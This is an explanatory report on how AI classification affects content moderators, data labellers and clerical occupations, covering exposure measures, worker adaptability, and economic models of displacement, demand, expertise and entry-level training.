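AI companies usually hire labellers through contractors, often in poorer countries. RMIT's newsletter mentions Kenya, Ghana and India. In the best-known case, Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling some of the most extreme texts used to train an earlier ChatGPT model. Contractors have also faced allegations of union busting and harsh performance targets. RMIT argues that using contractors has let AI companies deny responsibility for such conditions.

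Low pay does not protect these jobs from automation. A labeller who earns $2 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each of 50,000 short posts would take 417 hours and cost $833, compared with about $5 or less for the best models in Haman's test. Even at six seconds per post, the wages would be $167, at least 30 times the price of the model. For simple text labels, no wage that a person could live on is low enough to match these prices. Images and video cost more to process, and difficult tasks still need people to check the model.

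Better models also make ordinary human labels less useful for training. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of yes-or-no cases correctly, a labeller answers 80 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 21.8 percent of cases, and the labeller is right in only about one in nine of those disagreements. A company that trained the model on the labeller's corrections would mostly be teaching it mistakes. If a specialist with 99 percent accuracy checks the same cases instead, the specialist is right in three quarters of the disagreements. A developer can therefore pay a specialist many times more per label and still get better value.

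According to RMIT, companies are replacing basic classification workers with specialists. It cites The Economist's observation that job advertisements for annotators with PhDs are now "fairly common".

Specialist hiring will not help most of the people who lose simple labelling work. Hiring a physicist in Boston to check a model's reasoning does not replace a Kenyan labeller's income, even if the total number of annotators stays the same. In February 2026 Meta ended a major contract, which left more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya without jobs. RMIT does not give Meta's reason, so AI may not have been the direct cause, and Meta could have moved the work to another supplier or stopped a project. But the case shows how exposed these workers are to a single customer's decisions.

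The contractor in Dublin did both moderation and AI training, so its 720 workers could lose either kind of work. TikTok's "AI Data Operations" team suggests that moderators might be able to move into supplying data for the systems that moderate posts, although employers choose who gets to move, as Foxglove's account of the 11 analysts illustrates.

### Sparing people the worst material

Some of this work is not worth keeping for people. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years and is one of the four analysts in the second claim, told Elton about pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one firm were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, and that some at another became addicted to graphic content or drifted towards extreme views. Labellers face similar material. One person who tested the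 safety of Meta's AI said the job meant "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

Employers have tried to make the material easier to bear. In a 2020 US legal settlement, Meta agreed to provide counselling. It also lets reviewers blur images or remove their colour, but a recent Australian study questioned whether these techniques help much. Having a model judge the video protects moderators more fully, because nobody has to watch it. Meta says that repetitive reviews of graphic content are better suited to AI. According to TechRepublic, TikTok says that its moderators' exposure to graphic content has fallen by 76 percent.

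The size of the improvement depends on whether that figure describes each moderator or all of them together. If total exposure fell by 76 percent while the number of moderators fell by 41 percent, as it did in the EU, the average moderator's exposure fell by about 59 percent. That would still be a large improvement for those who remain. Dismissed moderators no longer see the material either, but they have lost their pay.

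The workers' own demands are useful evidence about how to weigh the harm of the work against the loss of the job. The moderators who took legal action in London described headaches, vertigo and memory loss, and software that penalised them for not moving the mouse. They still asked for reinstatement, and they were forming a union to improve working hours, sick pay and safety. They apparently preferred a safer version of the job to no job. This is a strong reason not to treat dismissal as a benefit to them. It does not prove that the work was good for them, since someone with rent to pay may accept a serious health risk, and trauma can appear after a person has decided to stay.

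Platforms keep the savings from automation and future workers avoid the harm, while moderators who have already been traumatised and dismissed get whatever their contracts provide. In Dublin, TikTok's redundancy terms included a lump sum with a month's pay for each year of service. The case for automating the most graphic reviews would be stronger if it included treatment for former moderators and longer support while they look for other work. For moderators who stay, RMIT suggests that companies bring more of the jobs in-house and support the staff properly.

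The remaining jobs may still be hard. A model can recognise a typical beheading video, but it is more likely to need a person for footage that could be either propaganda or news. A former Facebook moderator told RMIT that, unlike a user who can scroll past, a moderator has to watch a disturbing video to the end to find exactly where it breaks a rule. If AI handles the clear cases and people get the ambiguous ones, moderators will see fewer disturbing videos but will have to examine each one more closely.

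## Which occupations are exposed

Content moderators and data labellers mainly classify, but most office workers also do many other tasks. Economists estimate how much of such a varied job AI could affect by listing the occupation's tasks, rating each one and averaging the ratings to get an exposure score.

### Rating each task

Much of the later research uses the scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) published in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. People and, separately, GPT-4 sorted the work into three categories:

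- E0: a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- E1: someone using a chat window like ChatGPT's could do the task in half the time or less, at the same quality.
- E2: the chat window would not be enough, but software built on a language model could halve the time.

The main score, called β, is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks in those categories. The half weight allows for the additional investment that the software needs. Tasks that O*NET calls "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones.

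The table rates an invented claims clerk with five tasks.

| Task | Type | Weight | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming claims by type and code them | core | 2 | E1 |
| Write to claimants about decisions | core | 2 | E1 |
| Check each claim against the policy in the insurer's system | core | 2 | E2 |
| Phone garages and hospitals for missing documents | core | 2 | E0 |
| Open and scan the post | supplemental | 1 | E0 |

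The weights add up to 9. E1 is 4/9, or 0.44, and E2 is 2/9, or 0.22, so β is 0.44 plus half of 0.22, or about 0.56. Leaving out the tasks that need software would give 0.44, and counting them in full would give 0.67.

By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 without the software tasks, 0.30 when they get half weight and 0.46 when they get full weight. Using the half weight (β), Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half. They did not separate tasks in which a model would help a person from those in which it would replace one.

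Rating the tasks is itself a difficult classification job. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task belonged in E1. But each put only about 15 percent of tasks there, so chance would have produced about 75 percent agreement, and kappa was only about 0.23. They agreed much more closely on average scores for whole occupations, probably because some of the errors cancel out. An occupation's score is therefore more reliable than the label on any one of its tasks.

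The raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the jobs. They also rated many general activities without knowing which occupation was involved. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier at a counter and an online merchant who works entirely on a computer.

The ratings also describe the models of early 2023, which the raters had to assume could take in no more than 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. Companies have since built much of the software that was hypothetical then. The scores are probably too low for what AI can do in late 2026.

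### Counting what people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index is based on how people use AI rather than on what AI can do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, matches its customers' uses of the model to O*NET's tasks. It then divides the uses into automation, where the user hands over the whole task ("translate this into French"), and assistance, where the user and Claude work together on something such as a report.

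Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 52 percent of work on Claude's website involved assisting people rather than automating tasks, down from 57 percent a year earlier. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, Anthropic found in September 2025 that 77 percent of uses were automation. Large-scale classification is done mainly through these software connections, because pasting 50,000 claims into a chat window one at a time would be impractical.

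In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined the two approaches into a score they call *observed exposure*. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated tasks get full credit and assisted tasks get half. An occupation's score is the average credit across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

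Suppose the invented clerk spends 30 percent of the day sorting claims, which insurers have automated, and 20 percent writing letters with a model's help. Checking claims against policies takes another 25 percent, but it counts as zero because hardly anybody uses Claude for it yet. The other two tasks also count as zero. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.40, compared with a β of 0.56.

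The gap between capability and use is usually wider than that. Language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was only 33 percent. Eloundou and colleagues gave the highest exposure score to authorising drug refills and sending prescriptions to pharmacies, yet Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing this. Legal limits, the need for special software and human checking can limit the use of models for tasks they can do. The usage data are from August and November 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

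Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives at 70 percent. Thirty percent of workers had zero exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than those with zero exposure and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. About 17 percent of the most exposed quarter had a graduate degree, compared with under 5 percent of workers with zero exposure.

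Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, unemployment has not clearly risen more among the most exposed quarter of workers than in the group with zero exposure. The comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Massenkoff and McCrory did find that people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in highly exposed occupations 14 percent less often than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to education.

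Payroll data give some reason to separate AI uses that automate work from those that assist workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds weaker employment among young workers in occupations where automating uses are common, but no clear pattern where assisting uses are common.

The measure's usage data come only from Claude, whose popularity among programmers raises their score. The measure also misses automation that doesn't involve Claude, such as BLS's injury-coding software. Massenkoff and McCrory got nearly the same ranking of occupations when they weighted the tasks differently, but reweighting can't correct for data from a single company.

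### Occupations built around classification

The table lists occupations in which sorting cases is a large part of the work. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reproduces the capability scores, β, and the numbers employed. The other scores are observed exposure.

| Occupation | What workers sort | Score (%) | Type of score | US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
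| Customer service representatives | Enquiries and complaints | 70 | observed use | 2.8 million |
| Data entry keyers | Details from source documents | 67 | observed use | |
| Medical records specialists | Diagnoses and treatments | 67 | observed use | 194,000 |
| Legal secretaries and assistants | Legal papers | 75 | capability | 155,000 |
| Tax examiners and collectors | Tax returns | 62 | capability | 54,000 |
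| Eligibility interviewers, government programmes | Applications for benefits | 59 | capability | 156,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | Claims | 54 | capability | 229,000 |

The job numbers for customer service and medical records are calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. For example, the Bureau expects 13,800 more medical records jobs, an increase of 7.1 percent, which implies about 194,000 jobs in 2024.

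The two types of score are not directly comparable. Observed exposure gives full credit to an automated task even if it needs special software, whereas β gives such a task half credit. A data entry keyer with a score of 67 is therefore not necessarily more exposed than an insurance clerk with a score of 54.

A high score for observed use does not mean the model does the work well. According to Harici's *Anthropic study finds AI adoption remains well below its technical potential*, the medical records score reflects automated compiling, summarising and coding of patient data. But in Yock and colleagues' test, Claude made many mistakes on diagnosis codes. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic tried to account for performance by weighting tasks by how often Claude succeeded, and still found Claude proficient in large parts of a data entry keyer's job.

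Some of the most exposed workers are missing from such lists. The US classification has no separate occupation for content moderators, data labellers or contract lawyers who review documents. The contract lawyers' work is averaged with that of lawyers who argue in court. A job that consists almost entirely of classification can therefore be highly exposed while its occupation looks fairly safe.

### Clerical work, women and poorer countries

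UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that a quarter of jobs worldwide are in occupations exposed to AI, and that clerical jobs are among the most exposed because so much of the work is data entry, formatting and scheduling. The estimate comes from a 2025 index by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and a Polish research institute. The index draws on nearly 30,000 descriptions of work, worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models. The ILO expects most of the exposed jobs to change rather than disappear, but warns that partial automation could leave clerks with fewer responsibilities, stagnant pay and less security.

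Women are more likely than men to hold exposed jobs. Worldwide, 4.7 percent of women's employment falls into the ILO's highest risk category, compared with 2.4 percent of men's. In high-income countries the figure for women is 9.6 percent, nearly three times the figure for men. A separate ILO brief from March 2026, reported in Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026), found women more exposed than men in 88 percent of the countries it analysed. In the Philippines, more than 40 percent of women's jobs are exposed.

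American payroll records also show that women were more likely than men to work in highly exposed occupations. At the firms in Stanford's sample, 43.8 percent of women and 32.4 percent of men worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations in late 2022.

Occupations that the ILO counts as exposed provide 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones, presumably because fewer people in poor countries work in offices. The ILO cautions that lower exposure does not mean lower risk where labour protections are weak. For example, the Kenyan annotators lost their work when Meta ended a contract. Their country's average exposure did not protect them, because their customer was abroad.

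### Who would find it hardest to change jobs

The most exposed quarter of workers in Massenkoff and McCrory's study were well paid on average, but that average mixes programmers with data entry keyers. Losing a job costs some people much more than others. Manning and Aguirre measured this for 356 US occupations, which cover 96 percent of the workforce, using four characteristics:

- Savings, because people with money in the bank can look longer for a suitable job.
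- Age, because older people retrain and move less. One study they cite found displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.
- The local labour market, because there are more jobs to choose from where employment is dense.
- Transferable skills, because workers who can use what they know elsewhere lose less pay.

The fourth measure compares the skills in an occupation with those in every other, and gives more weight to large and growing occupations:

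transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations. General office work has 2 million jobs, a skill similarity of 0.9 and a projected decline of 10 percent. Care work has 3 million jobs, a similarity of 0.3 and projected growth of 20 percent. The clerk's transferability is (2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 × 1.2) / (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 1.2) = 2.7 / 5.4 = 0.5.

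Manning and Aguirre put the four characteristics on a common scale, average them with equal weights and convert the result to a percentile called *adaptive capacity*. If an occupation scores 15, only 15 percent of US workers are in occupations with lower scores.

Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million people are both highly exposed and in the bottom quarter for capacity. General office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000) make up more than four fifths of this group. Eligibility interviewers and tax examiners are also in it, with a capacity of 18, while insurance claims clerks, at 30, fall just outside it. About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt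 to AI-driven job displacement*.

Occupations with the same exposure score can differ widely in adaptive capacity. Payroll clerks and financial analysts both have a β of 50 percent, but payroll clerks have an adaptive capacity of 15 and financial analysts 99, so the same loss of work would probably hurt a payroll clerk far more.

The 6.1 million workers make up a similar share of local jobs in most urban areas, between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten. They are most concentrated in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. Their share is lower in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, at 2.9 percent.

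Adaptive capacity describes how well workers could cope with losing a job, not how likely they are to lose it. The evidence behind it comes from people who lost jobs while most of the economy continued as before. The formula for transferable skills does not account for whether the jobs a worker could move to are also exposed to AI. In the example, most of the clerk's score comes from general office work, which AI may be reducing at the same time. Scores for financial analysts and programmers are probably too high for the same reason, since their nearest alternatives are often exposed too. If many clerks moved into care work at once, competition for jobs could also lower pay there, a possibility that Manning and Aguirre raise for child care.

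### What a score leaves out

Exposure scores are a poor guide to how accurate the work has to be. Eloundou and colleagues counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. That test is reasonable for letters but weak for labels such as diagnosis codes, because a wrong code looks just like a right one until an insurer checks the record.

Exposure scores also leave out how serious an error would be. Employers should leave fewer cases to the model when mistakes are more serious, so two clerks with identical tasks and scores could see very different shares of their work automated.

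Legal duties also affect exposure. An eligibility interviewer's decision can deprive someone of a benefit, so automating it in the EU could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. Eloundou and colleagues noted that both people and GPT-4 had difficulty rating the exposure of tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement.

The average also doesn't show how the exposed tasks are spread across the job. If every task in one occupation would need special software (all E2), and another occupation has half its tasks in E1 and half in E0, both have a β of 0.5. With the software, workers in the first occupation could do all of their work in half the time, but half of the work in the second would stay as it is. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a theory that employment may not respond until AI reaches every task in a job, which would make the first occupation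 more vulnerable. Counting tasks without regard to their importance can instead overstate exposure, which is why Eloundou and colleagues found surprisingly high exposure for barbers.

Data entry keyers and medical records specialists have the same observed exposure, 67 percent, but different job prospects. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 26 percent fewer data entry keyers by 2035, although the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) has the whole economy adding 5.9 million jobs over the same decade. The Bureau's previous projections had medical records jobs growing by 7.1 percent from 2024 to 2034. The one-year difference between the two periods is very unlikely to explain the 33-point gap.

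Keyers are probably losing work to several technologies at once. Mobile devices and software that reads printed text can capture the information directly, so nobody has to type it in. Hospitals, by contrast, still need someone to be responsible for the codes that determine their payments, and health care is growing. One set of projections shows a similar contrast among secretaries. Employment is projected to grow 4.2 percent for medical secretaries and fall 1.6 percent for general secretaries, although their β values are close, at 62 and 59 percent.

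Massenkoff and McCrory found that BLS growth projections are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, but found no such relationship for β alone. The projected difference between an occupation with no exposure and one at 67 percent is only about 4 points, which is small compared with the gap between keyers and medical records specialists.

Massenkoff and McCrory note that earlier projections were little better than extending past trends. Exposure-style measures also have a poor record. A well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate a decade later.

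## How automating a task changes the number of jobs and their pay

An exposure score does not show how many people will still have jobs after AI takes over part of the work. Employment in an occupation can grow even when machines do most of the work, if the work becomes so cheap that customers want much more of it. Employment can also collapse after automation that saves the employer almost nothing.

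### Displacement, savings and new tasks

Economists usually analyse these outcomes with a task model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat the production of anything, such as a settled insurance claim, as a set of tasks, each of which goes to a worker or a machine. Technology then changes the demand for workers in three ways:

- The *displacement effect*: machines take over tasks that people did, so a smaller share of the value produced goes to wages.
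- The *productivity effect*: production costs less, so customers buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines don't do.
- The *reinstatement effect*: new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by workers' share of it. Displacement lowers that share and the productivity effect raises output, so total wages can rise or fall.

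Workers do worst when a machine replaces many of them but is barely cheaper, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Suppose an insurer pays $10 in wages to have a case sorted by hand. A new system removes 80 percent of the labour but costs $7.50 per case to run, so the total cost falls only to $9.50. The insurer still has a reason to switch, but a saving of 5 percent will hardly attract new customers. If the system cost 50 cents per case to run, it would displace the same amount of labour but save the insurer $7.50 per case.

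The system's $7.50 price is unlikely for sorting short texts, since a language model's fee is a fraction of a cent. It is more plausible for long records or for software that is expensive to connect to an employer's other systems.

New tasks have offset much of past displacement. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that job titles created after 1940 accounted for about 60 percent of American jobs by 2018. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* adds that new work pays a premium because few people yet have the expertise for it. But the rate at which new tasks appear varies. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

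The new jobs also tend to come later and at other firms. From 1982 to 1998, as computers spread, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of almost a million a year. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, simulated how an AI efficiency gain would affect paid hours across an economy. Hours fell by 4.6 percent before recovering when every firm got the gain at once, but by only a quarter of a percent when it spread over seven years. Even when the national average loss is small, one occupation can have large losses.

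Average pay can rise even when workers receive a smaller share of output. If their share drops from 60 to 55 percent while output per worker grows by 15 percent, average pay rises by about 5 percent (0.55 × 1.15 / 0.60 = 1.054). Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This is an average for the whole economy, and a claims clerk who loses a job to software may get none of that growth.

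### How many jobs remain when a case gets cheaper

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. It determines how much of the displaced work comes back. In the cheaper of the two systems above, the labour per case falls to 0.2 of its old level and the cost falls from $10 to $2.50, a quarter. If the price falls by as much as the cost, then

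employment = 0.2 × 4^elasticity

as a share of its old level. The last column gives the same calculation for the so-so system, which cuts the price by only 5 percent.

| Elasticity | Cases sorted, cheap system (old level = 100) | Jobs, cheap system (old level = 100) | Jobs, so-so system (old level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 21 |
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 800 | 160 | 22 |

Employment stays the same if 4 raised to the elasticity equals 5, which happens at an elasticity of about 1.16. The break-even point is above 1 because some of the spending now pays for the machine. At an elasticity of exactly 1, customers spend as much in total as before, but 50 cents of every $2.50 goes to the machine, which leaves only 80 percent for wages. For the so-so system, the break-even elasticity is about 31, far higher than any product is likely to have.

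Several assumptions hold this result up, and for classification work they often fail.

The first is that employers pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. With strong competition they mostly will, but an employer with few rivals can keep it as profit. If customers get only half the saving, the price falls to $6.25, and even at an elasticity of 1.5 employment drops to 40 percent of its old level. Some classification is not sold, such as BLS's injury coding. BLS collects the same number of reports whatever the coding costs, so the elasticity is zero and employment falls to 20 percent of its old level.

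The example also assumes that customers are buying the classification itself. Hospital patients buy treatment, and coding their records is a small part of the bill. If coding makes up 2 percent of a hospital's costs, a 75 percent saving on it lowers the price of a stay by 1.5 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the number of stays would rise by about 2 percent, and coders would still lose almost four fifths of their work. The same reasoning applies to most classification inside larger organisations, including claims processing and content moderation.

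A third assumption is that people keep a fifth of the work on every case. A better model might leave them only 2 percent. The cost would fall further, to 70 cents, but at an elasticity of 1.5 employment would be 108 percent of its old level instead of 160 percent. The break-even elasticity would rise to 1.47. If the model needs no human work, lower prices create no sorting jobs, however many more cases customers send.

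The calculation also holds wages constant and ignores how long customers take to respond. A firm can stop hiring sorters within a month, but its customers may need years to find uses for eight times as many sorted cases.

### Why demand grows and then levels off

The formula's last problem is that it uses the same elasticity from $10 down to $2.50. Elasticities usually change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses this to explain why the same industries first gained and later lost jobs while their machines kept improving.

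His model leaves out the cost of machines. If each worker produces A units, the price is the wage divided by A, and the number of workers is the quantity demanded divided by A. When A rises by 1 percent, employment changes by (elasticity of demand − 1) percent, so better machines increase employment if the elasticity is above 1 and reduce it if the elasticity is below 1.

Bessen attributes the change in elasticity to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for clothes they badly needed. As it got cheaper, they bought more clothes, and then curtains. As long as many valuable uses are still too expensive, a price cut adds a lot of demand. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, a further cut adds very little. Bessen fitted this model to long runs of US data and got rough estimates of the elasticity at the beginning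 and end.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but American consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed far more workers. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.02, by contrast, cutting the price to a tenth would raise sales by about 5 percent. The number of production workers in US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

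Some classification work may still be at the early stage. Hill (2026) suggests in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* that a firm that used to check 10 percent of its transactions could check all of them, or test each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. If software cuts the labour per check by 80 percent and the firm checks ten times as many transactions, it needs twice as many hours of human work. But the firm is then checking every transaction, so if the next model cuts the remaining labour by another 80 percent, the hours fall to 40 percent of the original level unless the firm thinks of new things to check.

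Hill presents this growth in demand as a hypothesis and lists conditions under which it fails. An organisation may have little use for more checks or may not trust the software. Preparing the evidence and handling exceptions may cost more than the checking. The law may also limit what the organisation can automate.

Bessen's best example from classification is legal review, where the employment of paralegals grew as software for searching documents in lawsuits boomed. But those tools needed people to label documents and read the results, while the language model in Redgrave's opioid test took lawyers only 18 hours to set up. Bessen also found that automation was the main reason for the disappearance of only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operators. Most jobs contain enough different tasks to survive the loss of a few, but operating an elevator was close to a single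 task, as labelling data is.

### Why pay and employment can move in opposite directions

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine record-keeping in 1980, and computers took over much of it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares what happened to the two occupations.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
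| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by about a third and their real pay rose 39 percent, while the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled and their real pay fell 13 percent.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left to people. For accounting clerks, software took over the easier part, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work was mostly problem solving, which takes training, so fewer people qualified and those who did could earn more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the part that needed knowledge, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. The remaining work was counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can learn, so more people could do the job and pay fell.

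The explanation depends on the remaining tasks staying together in one job. If an employer could give the accounting clerks' problem-solving to an accountant and the rest to a temp, the occupation might shrink.

Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, and treated rare, field-specific words in a description as signs that the task required expertise. Relative to the rest of the economy, occupations that lost their easier tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while those that lost their expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain workers. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those that lost them.

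Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason. Their model assumes an elasticity above 1, but if businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, they would have needed fewer clerks once clerks became more productive, as happened in Bessen's textile mills. This would not by itself explain the higher pay. The clerks of 1980 also did not necessarily get a 39 percent raise, since some of the increase in average pay may come from lower-paid clerks leaving the occupation.

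Automation could make classification jobs more expert or less expert, depending on how employers divide the work. If the model takes only the cases above a confidence threshold, people get the hard ones, which resembles what happened to accounting clerks. If the model instead picks the right diagnosis code out of 70,000 and a person only confirms that the record belongs to the right patient, the job loses its expert part and resembles the inventory clerk's. Harder cases raise pay only if few people can handle them. The Postal Service's keyers got harder addresses to read as the machines improved, but many people can read bad handwriting.

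Navigation apps automated the expert part of London taxi drivers' work. Drivers used to study for two to four years to memorise the city's streets and the shortest routes, but the apps gave the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. More people could then compete with taxis by driving passengers for a living.

### Deciding what to do with a label

The taxi example comes from a 2019 paper in *Artificial Intelligence* by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who divide decisions into prediction and judgement. *Prediction* means using existing data to fill in missing information, so classification is prediction where the missing information is the category. *Judgement* means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. In the earlier example of the insurer choosing a confidence threshold, the model supplied the probability that its label was right, but someone at the insurer had to decide whether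 a wrong label cost $5 or $100.

When prediction gets cheaper, the work of people who mainly predict loses value, while the work of people who act on predictions can gain value. Suppose an insurer spends $200 to investigate a suspicious claim and recovers $2,000 if the claim is fraudulent. If only 5 percent of the claims its old software flags are fraudulent, an investigation recovers $100 on average, which is less than it costs. If a better classifier raises the share to 40 percent, the average recovery rises to $800, and the insurer has a reason to hire investigators, though it may need fewer people to sort claims.

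Agrawal and colleagues expect people who screen résumés to lose in this way. Brain surgeons should gain from a device that predicts whether a piece of tissue is cancerous, because it helps them to remove the tumour and spare healthy tissue. It is harder to say whether radiologists will gain or lose. Image-reading software directly affects only two of the 29 tasks that O*NET lists for them. The others include advising doctors and supervising staff, but a hospital might give some of those to other people. Hospitals would also need fewer radiologists if reading became faster and the number of scans stayed the same.

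A serious objection to counting on judgement is that machines can learn it too. Agrawal and colleagues describe how software that records enough of a person's choices can predict what that person would choose and then make the choice itself. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they also showed that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement less valuable, and that people will hand over some decisions even when human input would have improved them.

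Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI systems to take over most judgement. They argue that the scarce human contribution will be verifying that the systems did the right thing. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts help to replace themselves because each decision they record can become training data. Meta's reviewers were in this position when the company trained its moderation models on their decisions in appeals.

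Even when people still make the judgements, this may not provide much work. An insurer has to decide only once what a wrong label costs, and software can then apply that decision to a million claims. Surgeons' jobs are safer because the right trade-off differs from patient to patient and surgeons also carry out the operation.

Verification has a similar limit when the task is classification, because the random sample used to measure a model's errors need not grow with the number of cases. More checking is necessary where each error harms someone, as in benefit decisions, and other models are a poor substitute for human checkers. Hill cites a study of nine leading models whose combined verdicts held about as much information as two independent votes. Someone also has to be responsible for the decision, which Hill treats as a separate function, *authorisation*. This requirement can protect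 a job, but one manager can authorise a policy that covers thousands of cases.

### Why entry-level jobs may go first

Beginners usually get the easy cases, which are also the ones a model with a confidence threshold takes. An employer can cut beginners without dismissing anyone by not hiring the next group. In many professions, the easy work also pays for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, named after the economist Gary Becker, Garicano explains that firms are reluctant to pay for general skills because a rival can hire the worker once the training is over. Law firms get round this by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by new lawyers, who earn money for the firm while they learn. If a model reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

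AI also makes a fully trained worker more productive, which gives firms a reason to keep training people. Luis Rayo describes the two effects as "a race" (Kellogg Insight, 2026). Garicano and Rayo (2025) conclude in *Training in the Age of AI* that training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI if the value of what a trained worker produces with AI is more than e (about 2.72) times the value of what AI produces alone.

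Suppose AI alone produces work worth $40 an hour and a trained lawyer using it produces $150. The ratio is 3.75, high enough that training is not at risk. If better models raise the first figure to $80 and the second to $180, the lawyer is more productive, but the ratio falls to 2.25. Training then gets shorter because the firm has less knowledge left to sell to the trainee, and further progress in AI could end it altogether. The threshold between these two cases comes from a stylised model with one expert and one trainee, so its exact value matters less than the direction of the effect.

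Automation can reduce the supply of experts even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models beginners who work next to an expert to learn skills that nobody can write down. Suppose the best legal team in a city has ten juniors and, after automating some of their work, needs six. The other four find jobs with weaker teams. Output rises at once, because the machines are more productive and the weaker teams gain staff, but fewer people in the next generation have learned from the best experts.

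In Ide's model, juniors would pay to stay with the best team because it raises their later earnings. But they have no savings, and banks will not lend against skills they cannot repossess, so juniors can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. Automation can instead let more juniors learn from the experts than before, if it frees enough of the experts' time for them to run two teams of six. New tasks for juniors have the same benefit. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI, which shows weaker employment for juniors in exposed occupations, fits displacement of juniors better than either of these cases.

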